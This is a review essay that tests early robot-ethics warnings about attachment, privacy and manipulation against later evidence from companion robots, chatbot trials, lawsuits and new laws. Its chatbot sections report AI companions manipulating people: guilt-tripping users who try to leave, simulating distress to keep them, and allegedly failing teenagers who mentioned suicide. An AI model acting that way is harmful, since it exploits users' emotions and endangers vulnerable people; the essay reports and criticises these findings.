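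The funerals are good evidence that owners were attached to their Aibos, but weak evidence of the delusion that Sparrow and Sparrow feared. Japanese temples and shrines also hold services for worn-out needles and old dolls, and the people who attend do not usually think the needles were alive. Many Aibo owners probably wanted to thank their robots and to know that the parts would be used to repair others.

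### Did anyone foresee the closures?

None of the early works on privacy and care discussed here lists this danger. Denning and colleagues' questions for designers cover a robot's sensors, users and surroundings, but not what happens if its maker closes. Calo's three effects all concern privacy, and the Sharkeys' six concerns about elder care do not include the loss of the robot itself.

The closest prediction may be a work of fiction, Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), about people who raise intelligent digital pets. The company that created the pets closes, the virtual world they live in becomes obsolete, and a small group of owners struggles to pay for new software to keep the pets running. Moxie's owners faced a simpler version of this problem 14 years later.

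Ethicists could have noticed the danger too, since Sony had discontinued Aibo in 2006. Perhaps they missed it because they were asking what would happen if robots succeeded and became common. Jibo and Moxie caused this harm because they sold well enough for some families to become attached to them, but not well enough to keep their makers in business.

### Can a loved robot sell things?

In another chapter of *Robot Ethics*, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz warned that a company could also use an owner's bond with a robot to persuade her to buy its products. Empathy and guilt normally stop a friend from taking advantage of her, but a robot has neither, so the only restraints are those the company chooses to build in.

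Cayla, the doll that Germany banned, is the best example of a physical machine doing something like this. In December 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council reported that the doll was programmed to say how much it loved Disney films, and that the company behind its app had a commercial relationship with Disney. This was hidden advertising to children through a toy presented as their friend. But the council did not measure whether the children asked for more Disney films, or whether those fondest of the doll were easier to persuade.

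Pepper has promoted products too, as when Nestlé began using it in 2014 to sell coffee machines in Japanese shops. But a customer who meets a robot in a shop has no bond with it for the company to exploit, so this is closer to an ordinary sales display. Axelsson and colleagues still described using data from sociable machines to influence purchases as something researchers "anticipate". There is more to say about manipulation by chatbots, which reach far more people.

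Companies might also sell robots cheaply and profit from the data. Robohub's *Is surveillance the new business model for consumer robotics?* (2014) raised this suspicion in an interview with Calo after Google had bought several robotics companies. Those purchases did not lead to a Google companion robot, so they were no test of the idea.

A company can also profit from attachment without making the robot advertise anything. Lovot's owners pay a monthly fee, and someone who loves a robot will probably pay more to keep it than she would to keep an appliance. That gives the company power over her, but the fee is not necessarily unfair, because servers and repairs cost money. Jibo's owners might have gladly paid a monthly fee if it had kept the company open.

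Calo, Scheutz, and Denning and colleagues wrote mostly about what "could" or "might" happen. Each warning is judged below as a claim that the harm would happen to some people.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Outsiders will be able to see and hear inside homes through insecure robots (Denning and colleagues; Calo) | Borne out, mostly by cleaning robots |
| Attackers will use household robots to distress people or pets (Denning and colleagues) | Borne out, in a few known cases |
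| Attackers will combine several robots, for example to copy keys (Denning and colleagues) | Untested, because few homes have robots with hands |
| Records of conversations with social machines will be unusually revealing (Calo) | Borne out, in talking toys |
| A robot's presence will interrupt people's solitude (Calo) | Undecided for lack of data |
| Monitoring robots will intrude on old people's privacy (the Sharkeys) | Undecided for lack of data |
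| Companies will use people's bonds with robots to sell products (Scheutz) | Undecided for lack of data; one doll contained hidden advertising |

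## Did the predicted harms arrive through chatbots instead?

Some of the predicted harms did arrive through chatbots. Companion chatbots have no body, but they create the kind of one-sided bond that Sherry Turkle and Matthias Scheutz described, and they have reached far more people than companion robots. Turkle mainly feared that such bonds would draw people away from one another, and the evidence on that is still mixed. The most serious cases, in which teenagers died after long use of a chatbot, also involve failures that writers on robots hardly discussed.

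### How a social cue could lead to isolation

In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, Turkle (2007) argued that people evolved without needing to tell real relationships from simulated ones. A machine that makes eye contact or follows a person's movements therefore presses what she called "Darwinian buttons", and people respond as if somebody were there. If the machine also asks for care, they start to look after it and hope it cares about them. She thought being needed by a computer bonded people to it more strongly than anything else did.

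In the last step, users compare the machine with people, who are less predictable and more demanding. A graduate student told Turkle that she would trade her boyfriend for a "sophisticated Japanese robot" if it behaved caringly. Turkle wondered whether human relationships would come to "just seem too hard".

Turkle had seen the early steps. In 2001 she and her colleagues let 30 children play with Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, and then had its developer show them the long list of instructions that controlled it. Within minutes the children were competing for Cog's attention again. For her book *Alone Together* (2011), she gave a robotic baby doll to Andy, a lonely 76-year-old in a nursing home. He said he knew it was a toy, but he told it he loved it, and after three months he renamed it after his ex-wife.

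Turkle had much less evidence for the last step. When residents of the homes could choose between a robot and a conversation with one of her researchers, most chose the researcher.

Scheutz, in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, was more concerned with who might exploit the bond. Human emotions evolved among creatures that share them, but a robot does not share them. The company that sells a robot, or a hacker, could use the owner's trust to make her buy things. Scheutz thought social robots might even "completely destroy human societies". As a defence, he suggested building robots that could have feelings about themselves and others.

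Royakkers and van Est wrote in 2015 that Turkle's ideas about lost social skills "remain speculations", because researchers had done so little work on how social robots affect people. That was fair at the time.

### Who expected a companion without a body?

Turkle applied her argument to on-screen characters as well as robots. She studied the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet on a small screen in a plastic egg, alongside the robots Aibo and Paro. An excerpt from her book in WBUR's *MIT Professor Calls For Facing The True Costs Of Technology* (2011) describes Milo, a "virtual human" from Microsoft. In the company's video, a young man confides in Milo after his parents tell him off. According to ASME, the American engineering society, Turkle later found that people who asked Apple's voice assistant Siri to locate a friend soon began to imagine Siri as a friend. But robots remained her main example.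 In Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), she was still writing about the appeal of "robotic companions".

The worry about software is much older. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out words and turning them into questions. If someone typed that her mother was making her angry, ELIZA might prompt her to say more about her family. Weizenbaum was surprised that his students were eager to talk to it and that some wanted to be alone with it. He came to think this was immoral, because patients should confide in a listener who understands what they say. Turkle was teaching with him when his book on the subject came out in 1976. She thought then that ELIZA was no more threatening than an interactive diary, but by 2007 she suspected that she had underestimated the bond people formed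 with it.

In *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions*, a 2010 collection he edited, the British computer scientist Yorick Wilks imagined a conversational program that would get to know its owner over many years and could run on a phone as well as in a robot. Anyone who followed this work had good reason to expect companion chatbots.

*The Burden of Embodied Autonomy*, by Scheutz and Crowell, argued that people would treat a robot differently from a computer because it had a body and acted on its own. Some of their evidence counted against this, because people had already reacted to a computer in more human ways when its style was chatty, emotional and humorous. Scheutz and Crowell were still running experiments on whether people expected a robot to converse differently from a desktop computer.

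A decade later, Arnold and Scheutz's *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* still stressed touch and physical presence, citing preliminary work in which people found a robot more persuasive in the room than on a screen. A body may well strengthen a person's bond with a machine, but that does not show that the bond depends on it.

### How many people use them?

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) lists more than 660 million users for the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, 28 million active users for Character.AI, 4 million for Chai and 2.5 million for Replika. The figures for XiaoIce, Chai and Replika are out of date, because *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) had already given them. XiaoIce's total may include people who tried it only once. Even so, Replika, the smallest of the four, has roughly ten times as many users as Aibo and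 Pepper had known buyers.

Surveys are a better guide than companies' totals. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion. De Freitas reports that 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% did so daily. A third had chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation. But only 12% used one for emotional or mental health support, so the 72% includes many teenagers who were curious or wanted entertainment.

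For companionship and emotional support, adults use general assistants more than dedicated companions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Of these users, 68% had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and only 5% a product designed for companionship. Wilks had expected people to acquire a companion on purpose, but many seem to have found one in a tool they already used.

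### Creating a bond by turning a dial

Kirk and colleagues then tested whether social cues alone can create attachment. They took Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, and found a direction in its internal activity that made its replies warmer and more eager for a relationship. They could add or subtract this direction while the model was writing:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's internal activity, v is the direction and λ is the dose. At λ = +1 the model joked, described feelings and showed interest in the user as a friend might. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 2,028 adults to one dose and had them talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

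On scales from 0 to 100, people given a warm model felt about 10 points more understood than people given a cold one, and about 6 points sadder when their conversations ended. People were assigned to models at random, so the warmth must have caused the difference. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm models, and the warmest ones put people off.

The chatbots' appeal faded faster than participants' attachment to them. In the first session, participants found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at parting grew and the feeling of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues compare this to other habits in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Four weeks of conversation did not discernibly improve participants' mental or social health.

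This strongly supports the first half of Turkle's argument. Making the machine's words more sociable was enough to increase attachment, even though it had no eyes, fur or voice. The effects were modest, though, and a month of short conversations cannot show what happens to someone who spends hours a day with a chatbot for years.

Ordinary chatbots also show these cues. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found more relationship-seeking behavior in the newer ones. The typical 2025 model behaved like their own model, set to a relationship-seeking dose of about 0.28, although most companies sell such models as assistants.

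### Do chatbots make people less lonely?

AI companions do relieve loneliness for a while. De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People underestimated how much it would help. Most of the benefit seemed to come from feeling heard, which mattered more than how well the chatbot handled the conversation.

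In a further experiment, the relief came back each day for a week but did not build up. De Freitas's later review therefore describes it as short-term rather than lasting. The human in the comparison was a stranger, so the result does not suggest that a chatbot is as good as a friend.

The Sharkeys had wanted robots to be compared with human company. De Freitas describes a study by Li and colleagues that came close to this, but with a chatbot. Participants texted every day with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen human peer, and the peer reduced loneliness more. De Freitas cautions that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. But meeting someone may be part of what makes a human peer valuable.

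Some users report much larger benefits. In one study, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. In a six-week trial, college students who received a companion designed for wellbeing did better emotionally and felt more connected to their university than students who received nothing. The increased sense of connection goes against Turkle's expectation, though a chatbot designed for wellbeing may have different effects from one designed to keep people talking.

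### Do users see less of other people?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with real people, even after the researchers adjusted for how they scored on these measures at the start.

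This does not prove that chatbots cause loneliness, though people often take it as proof. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those having a bad month may have talked to it longer. Across the whole study, people became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. Every participant had a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out that holidays or the season caused these changes.

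The randomised comparisons gave less clear results. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users at the same level of use, but these advantages faded among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones did. Neither pattern fits the simple view that more humanlike or intimate conversation does more harm.

Longer studies follow people who already use chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described companionship as part of the relationship rose from 173 to 217. More intensive users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

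Zhang and colleagues report these links in standard deviations. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. One standard deviation less time with others went with about 0.14 lower wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through lost company:

0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02

This is very small for an average user, although a few people could be badly affected without changing the average much. The researchers measured chatbot use, social contact and wellbeing at the same follow-up, so some users may have lost touch with friends before turning to the chatbot.

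*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) was better able to examine the order of events because it followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year, surveying them four times. When Folk and Dunn used a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, disconnected people turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. They urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

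The risk may depend on who uses the chatbot. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), wellbeing was lower among people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from AI companions. Turkle worried about these people most, but they are also the most likely to have had low wellbeing before they used AI companions.

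A trial lasting a year or more would settle the question if it randomly assigned lonely people to a companion chatbot, regular contact with a person, or neither, and recorded how much time they all spent with friends and family. The main difficulty now would be keeping the third group from using chatbots.

### Making it harder to say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how AI companions respond when a user tries to leave. They had a language model play the user on six popular apps, chat for a few turns and then say goodbye, 1,200 times in all. In 37% of cases, the companion replied with an emotional tactic, such as trying to make the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something the user would miss.

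The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them more likely to say they would stop using the app, so companies that use them may lose customers.

Scheutz had warned that machines could take advantage of people's emotional reactions, and these apps do. His example was selling products, while companies use these apps to get more of users' time, which they can turn into money through advertising and subscriptions. The experiment tested ordinary adults in short chats, so it shows that emotional pressure can work on people with no long attachment to a chatbot, but not how much more effective it is on someone who loves one.

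Turkle's point about care looks especially perceptive here. De Freitas (2026) argues that some apps keep users by simulating distress, so that leaving feels like abandoning someone who needs them. He quotes one companion's message, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Turkle had described the same pull in the Tamagotchi, which would die if its owner neglected it. De Freitas also predicts, as a hypothesis to test, that people who feel responsible for a chatbot will have less care left for other people.

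### Replika's change of personality

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Luka removed the app's erotic roleplay the same month. Many paying users had treated their Replika as a romantic partner, and they now received messages rejecting their advances. Luka restored the feature in March for people who had joined before February.

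De Freitas describes research comparing Reddit posts from before and after the change. Users expressed more sadness and poorer mental health afterwards, and some wrote that the companion they knew was gone. The reaction was stronger than when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. In a survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. They also felt closer to it than to anyone except family.

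People who post on Reddit are probably more upset than those who don't, and people are poor at predicting their own grief. Still, the response resembles that of the families who lost Jibo and Moxie. Replika's users also learned that a company can change a companion's character without changing its name or face.

### The deaths of Character.AI users

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he had become attached to one of its characters and withdrawn from his ordinary life, and that the company had released a dangerous product without proper safeguards. In September 2025, a Colorado family sued over the death of their 13-year-old daughter, Juliana Peralta, alleging that she had told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and that it had not directed her to sources of help.

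In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle these cases and several other families', so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused either death.

The lawsuits cannot show how common such harm is, because some of the app's tens of millions of mostly young users would have died by suicide even if the app had never existed. The 3% of Replika users who credited the app with helping to save them can't know what they would have done without it, so their reports don't show that chatbots prevent more deaths than they contribute to. But even without knowing how common the harm is, a company can see that a product used by distressed children must respond properly when one of them mentions suicide. De Freitas cites audits that found companion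 apps often responded inappropriately to depression and thoughts of self-harm.

Turkle's argument covers only part of what the families alleged, the withdrawal into an undemanding relationship. The alleged failure to respond to a crisis is closer to Weizenbaum's 1976 complaint that people were confiding in a program that could not understand what they told it.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says the service will keep running and the new owner will receive user data, except the accounts and data of under-18s. Adult users are in much the same position as iRobot's customers, but with more private data at stake.

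### What the laws require

California's SB 243, which Senator Steve Padilla wrote before his moratorium on chatbot toys, took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind her at least every three hours that she is talking to a machine and should take a break. They must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for her. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Starting in July 2027, companies must report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

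New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a crisis procedure and regular reminders. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025.

The crisis procedures address the failures that the families alleged. The reminders look weaker if Turkle was right. Half an hour of explanation made almost no difference to how children treated Cog, and a teenager who already knows that her companion is software may not feel any less attached when a message reminds her. The children who met Cog were aged 5 to 13 and had a robot in front of them, so researchers should test the reminders directly. A break every three hours could also help by interrupting a long session.

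SB 243, like the later law on toys, defines a companion chatbot by the relationship it offers, which is close to how Turkle defined her subject. A law written around robots would not have covered Character.AI.

### Were the ethicists right about the harm and wrong about the machine?

The warnings about attachment match what happened well. Turkle explained why people would bond with something that only seemed to care, and Kirk and colleagues produced that effect in a controlled trial. Scheutz expected someone to exploit people's social emotions for gain, and companion apps now do so routinely.

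The people harmed by chatbots only partly match those the early warnings were about. Turkle feared for children and old people, and the Sharkeys mostly for children under five. The known deaths involved teenagers, who could find and use an app by themselves, whereas many of the early warnings assumed that a parent or a care home would choose the machine for somebody else.

A robot's body also mattered less than Scheutz and Crowell expected. They may still be right that a body adds something, because nobody seems to have tested the same companion on people with and without a body over several months. But robots were not different enough from ordinary computers to justify leaving computers out of the discussion.

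Much of the practical advice was also limited by the assumption that the harms would come from robots. Scheutz's proposal to give robots feelings would not have helped Replika's users, and a campaign against sex robots does not cover erotic chatbots. The Sharkeys later proposed that makers should prove the benefits of robots before selling them to vulnerable people. That rule would have worked well for software too, but they proposed it for robots.

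A warning that could hardly fail also deserves little credit. Almost any popular technology will leave some of its users lonelier. Psychologists worried in the 1990s that the home internet would crowd out friends and family, and *Alone Together* itself covers smartphones and virtual worlds as well as robots. Turkle's claim is more specific because she attributes the loneliness to people getting used to undemanding company. It would be wrong if users of such companions kept seeing their friends as much as before. Studies so far conflict on this, so she deserves credit for explaining the bond between users and their companions, but not yet for predicting its effect on users' other relationships.

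| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| People will form one-sided bonds with machines that give social cues (Turkle; Scheutz) | Borne out, in robots and on a much larger scale in chatbots |
| Machines that ask for care will hold people most strongly (Turkle) | Undecided for lack of data |
| People used to undemanding company will withdraw from other people (Turkle) | Undecided for lack of data |
| Machines will exploit people's social emotions for someone else's gain (Scheutz) | Borne out in another technology, chatbots |
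| A body will make people treat robots differently from computers (Scheutz and Crowell) | Undecided for lack of data on lasting bonds; people do bond with software |
| Confiding in a program that cannot understand is wrong (Weizenbaum) | None, because it is a moral judgement |

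## Did the warnings themselves change what happened?

The early warnings probably did little to prevent the harms they described. Before 2025, almost nothing that came out of robot ethics was legally binding on manufacturers, and no company is known to have redesigned or withdrawn a companion or care robot because of it. These robots also stayed rare in countries whose governments promoted them, which suggests that the warnings were not what kept them rare. Whether the warnings had an effect still needs testing, because a prediction can look wrong when the warning helped prevent the harm.

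### How a good warning can look mistaken

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to make it true. If enough people believe a rumour that a sound bank is failing, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. In a self-defeating prophecy, people prevent a harm because they were warned about it, and the warning then seems unfounded.

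The millennium bug started a long argument about whether warnings had prevented the trouble they predicted. Companies and governments spent enormous sums repairing computers that stored years as two digits, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Sceptics pointed out that Italy and South Korea had spent much less and had little more trouble. Defenders of the spending replied that those countries had benefited from software that others had repaired.

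A warning about robots deserves credit only if somebody with power over the robots heeded it, acted differently as a result, and so prevented a harm that would otherwise have happened. The roboticist Tony Prescott gives a reason to be strict about that last condition. Prescott (2013), in *Sunny uplands or slippery slopes?*, compares the ethicists' worst cases to a falling tree that may knock over its neighbour. If each tree has a 90% chance of bringing down the next, the expected number of fallen trees is

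1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10

so most of a large forest stays standing even though every step was likely.

Prescott then lists what would have to happen for robots to leave old people isolated. The robots would have to work without supervision, and carers would have to use none of the time saved to keep old people company. Old people would have to do nothing to replace the lost contact, and whoever runs their care would have to think that contact unimportant. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be only 24% (0.7⁴). They aren't fully independent, since a government desperate to save money makes several of them more likely. Still, there are many reasons besides a warning that a harm might not occur.

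### From a forgotten charter to a European law

| Document | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's robot ethics charter (drafted 2007) | How people and robots should live together | Never adopted |
| EPSRC Principles of Robotics, Britain (written 2010, published 2011) | Safety, privacy, responsibility, deceiving vulnerable users | None |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Physical safety of personal care robots | Voluntary standard |
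| BS 8611, Britain (2016, revised 2023) | Ethical hazards, including deception | Voluntary guidance |
| European Parliament resolution on robotics (2017) | Liability, care, emotional attachment | Not binding |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Harmful manipulation, telling people they are dealing with a machine | Law, in stages from February 2025 |

South Korea's charter had the most ambitious start. Kim Dae-Won, a Myongji University professor, led a team of 12 scientists, doctors, psychologists and robot developers who were to release it by the end of 2007 (Dawn, *S Korea on way to becoming full fledged robot producer*). Kim thought people and robots might be living together "probably within 10 years". *The Threat of AI and Our Response* (Hwang and Park, 2020) dates a seven-chapter draft to March 2007. A student at a robot club told Reuters that robot ethics would mean restrictions on building robots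 (*South Korean government outlines an ethical code*, 2007).

The student's worry was unfounded, because the government wanted the charter to help the robot industry grow, and it was still only a draft in 2024. Korea's law on intelligent robots does provide for a charter. In the table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, that article comes straight after one on distributing robots to disadvantaged people. A decree listed under the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2024) has an article on recommending that buyers purchase robots. The government announced new ethics principles for AI in August 2026, but experts told The Korea Times that these had no legal force either (*Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, 2026).

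The British principles have a clearer link to the ethicists. EPSRC, the public body that funds engineering research, helped organise a retreat in September 2010. Its participants included Joanna Bryson and Blay Whitby, who had each commented on the Sharkeys' paper about robot nannies. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprints the group's five rules. The fourth is that designers should not use the illusion of emotions to exploit vulnerable users. The group feared that once somebody loved a robot toy, its manufacturer could claim that the toy had needs and charge the owner for meeting them. They wanted owners to be able to "lift the curtain" and find out what the machine really was, perhaps through a bar code or a public database.

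In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) recalls that the funders feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The government also wanted to turn media attention away from people promoting fear of robots, but the rule against deception came from the academics. So the warnings reached the government, but its main response was to reassure the public. Five years later, Bryson wanted the principles to become law but did not know how that might happen.

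The warnings did lead to BS 8611, a British standard that lists 20 ethical hazards, including deception, addiction and loss of privacy. The University of the West of England's *Robot ethics to ethical robots* reports that the principles prompted the formation of the group that drafted the standard. The university submitted this document to a national assessment that rewards research for its effects outside universities, so it had good reason to mention any robot that a company had changed in response. Under industry, the document lists a set of AI principles from a federation of unions and an ethics statement from a company called Sastra Robotics. It names no altered product or cancelled purchase. This is one university's account, but its professor Alan Winfield worked on both the principles and their later use, so the university would probably have known of a good example.

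### The teddy bear that needed to sleep

A worked example shows how applying the standard could prevent the harm a warning predicts. *RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) assesses an imaginary robot teddy bear that tells stories, recognises its owner's face and lets parents watch and speak through it. The paper rates each risk as high, medium or low and suggests a remedy for each.

They cite the Sharkeys on the danger that a child will play obsessively, which the bear could prevent by announcing that it needs to sleep. They also cite Sparrow and Sparrow on the danger that she will believe the bear loves her, so it would never say "I like you". They recommended removing the child-minding function because they saw a serious risk that parents would come to rely on it. If a manufacturer did all this, children would be safer and the Sharkeys' fears would look exaggerated.

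But nobody sold RoboTed. Two of the real talking toys that PIRG tested in 2025 sometimes discouraged testers from leaving, which is nearly the opposite of RoboTed's asking for a nap. Even this careful assessment does not mention unsuitable answers about sex or matches, the main fault that testers later found. Nor does it consider what happens to an internet-dependent bear if its maker closes, although Jibo's owners had faced that problem a year earlier. Winfield and Winkle warn that the method depends on the imagination of the people using it.

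ISO 13482 has had more influence on actual machines. Panasonic, for example, obtained certification in 2014 for Resyone, a bed that partly converts into a wheelchair. But ISO 13482 is a safety standard that does not address loneliness or deception, and engineers already knew, without philosophers' warnings, that a heavy robot can hurt someone. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), the standard covers mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people, but not robot toys.

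### Europe's rules came late

The European Parliament's resolution of February 2017 repeated several of the ethicists' concerns. It stated that replacing people with robots could dehumanise care, and it called for special attention to the emotional bonds that children and old people might form with robots. An attached code directed designers to make robots identifiable as robots.

The public argument was mostly about one paragraph in the European Parliament's recommendations, which suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing* (De Pagter, 2021) reports that 156 AI experts from 14 European countries signed an open letter against the recommendations. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, never took up the idea.

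The AI Act is the first of these documents to legally bind manufacturers. Article 5 bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploits people's age, disability or poverty, to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The ban took effect in February 2025, and the duty to inform was originally due to follow in August 2026.

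Both articles resemble the fourth British rule, and there is some evidence of influence. Mark Coeckelbergh, who had written about deception by robots, belonged to the expert group whose 2019 guidelines for the Commission included people's right to know when they are dealing with an AI. But lawmakers might have thought of such a simple rule anyway. Either way, the Act came too late to explain why harms from robots had not appeared by 2024. When Germany's regulator acted against a social robot, the doll Cayla, in 2017, it used an older law against hidden listening devices.

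De Pagter argues that speculative debate is useful because it helps governments think about a technology before it is widespread. The duty to disclose is a fair example. It did little for owners of companion robots, but similar rules now apply to chatbots, although the people who first proposed them were mostly not thinking of chatbots.

### Did ethicists turn the public against care robots?

Warnings can also put buyers off. In 2012, Eurobarometer, the European Union's polling programme, asked people where robots should be banned. Prescott reports that 60% chose the care of children, the elderly and the disabled, while only 7% chose military uses. He worried that people were turning against robot carers before any really existed, and thought ethicists' worst-case scenarios could feed fears that science fiction had already created.

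The main papers by the Sparrows and the Sharkeys came out before the survey, so they could have influenced the answers. Without a similar survey from before 2006, nobody can say whether opinion changed after they appeared. But a large influence is unlikely, because Noel Sharkey campaigned just as publicly against armed robots and helped found an international committee against them in 2009, yet hardly any respondents wanted to ban military uses. Respondents may have been thinking of bomb disposal, which would explain part of the gap. A simpler explanation for the rest is that most people already disliked the thought of a machine looking after their mother, and the ethicists shared that feeling.

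The dislike did not stop public funding either. Sparrow names two EU-funded projects, ACCOMPANY and HOBBIT, that were running in the years after the survey and aimed to build robots to help old people stay in their own homes.

### Price, ability, upkeep and boredom

The ordinary explanations for slow adoption fit the facts better than the warnings do. Sparrow, who would have had reason to credit the critics, gives several. Robots still had trouble recognising objects in cluttered homes. They were expensive, needed technical support and would soon become obsolete, because batteries, cables and qualified technicians disappear once other owners move on to a newer model. They also competed with cheaper alternatives, such as alarm pendants that report falls, laptops that let people see a doctor by video, and handrails, which need no updates.

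None of these causes is enough on its own. Even cheap entertainment robots sold far below the industry's forecast, and price can't explain that. Boredom or weak abilities seem more likely. The nursing home that James Wright studied gave up its robots only after trying them, which suggests that the problems were the robots' abilities and upkeep.

Warnings did not keep people away from robot vacuums or chatbots. Families bought millions of vacuums despite the security warnings of 2009. When chatbots offered conversation at little or no cost and with no repairs, hundreds of millions of people used them despite Turkle's book.

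### Strict and permissive countries

If rules inspired by ethicists had held robots back, permissive countries should have more robots than strict ones. This is hard to test because hardly any countries were strict before 2025. The EU had only a resolution, and Britain had only guidance. South Korea's general AI law took effect only on 22 January 2026, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), six years after the last date the government gave for a robot in every home.

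Robots also did badly in permissive countries. South Korea promoted household robots and missed all its targets. Japan subsidised care robots for a decade, and they still spread slowly. Jibo and Moxie failed in the United States, which had no special rules for them. A defender of the warnings could reply, as with the millennium bug, that companies selling worldwide design for the most cautious market, but this is less convincing because there was no cautious market.

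The roboethics roadmap and Sparrow and Sparrow's paper on elder care also came too late to influence Sony's decision to end Aibo and QRIO in January 2006. Sparrow had published an article on robot dogs in 2002, but Sony had sufficient commercial reasons for its decision.

Ordinary liability law may have mattered more than the warnings. Bryson expected it to deter companies from advertising robot nannies, but it existed long before roboethics. Staff shortages also gave Japanese nursing homes a reason to keep their carers, independent of the warnings.

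Warnings about most of the robots discussed here did very little to prevent the outcomes they predicted. The main exception is childlike sex dolls, where objections led to bans that clearly changed what buyers could own, whether or not they prevented any abuse.

### Could talk of robot care fulfil itself?

Supporters of care robots often say that some old people would freely choose a robot over a human carer. Sparrow accepted that this might be true, but feared that emphasising it could make it a self-fulfilling prophecy. Governments impressed by the idea would invest in robots instead of paying carers better. Old people would then have to choose between a robot and no help, and many would take the robot. Since people tend to adapt to what they can get, they might even say they were happy with it, which would make the supporters seem to have been right.

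The first step has partly happened. Japan and South Korea have spent public money on robots for old people, and in 2024 Japan relaxed staffing rules for some homes that use advanced technology. But the spending has not made robots common, so most old people have not faced the choice that Sparrow described. It is unclear whether the subsidies took money away from carers' wages. A study could compare what Japan's prefectures spent on robots with what they spent on recruiting and paying carers, and ask residents what help they had wanted before anyone offered them a robot.

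| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A Korean robot ethics charter by the end of 2007 (Kim's team) | Wrong |
| People and robots living together within about 10 years (Kim) | Wrong for sociable robots |
| Robot ethics, once in force, will restrict the building of robots (the Korean student) | Untested in South Korea, where the charter never came into force |
| Manufacturers could use a robot's supposed needs to exploit attached owners (Boden and colleagues) | Borne out in another technology, chatbots, though mainly to gain users' time |
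| Fear of robots could lead to laws against useful care robots (Prescott) | Wrong so far; no major country has banned them |
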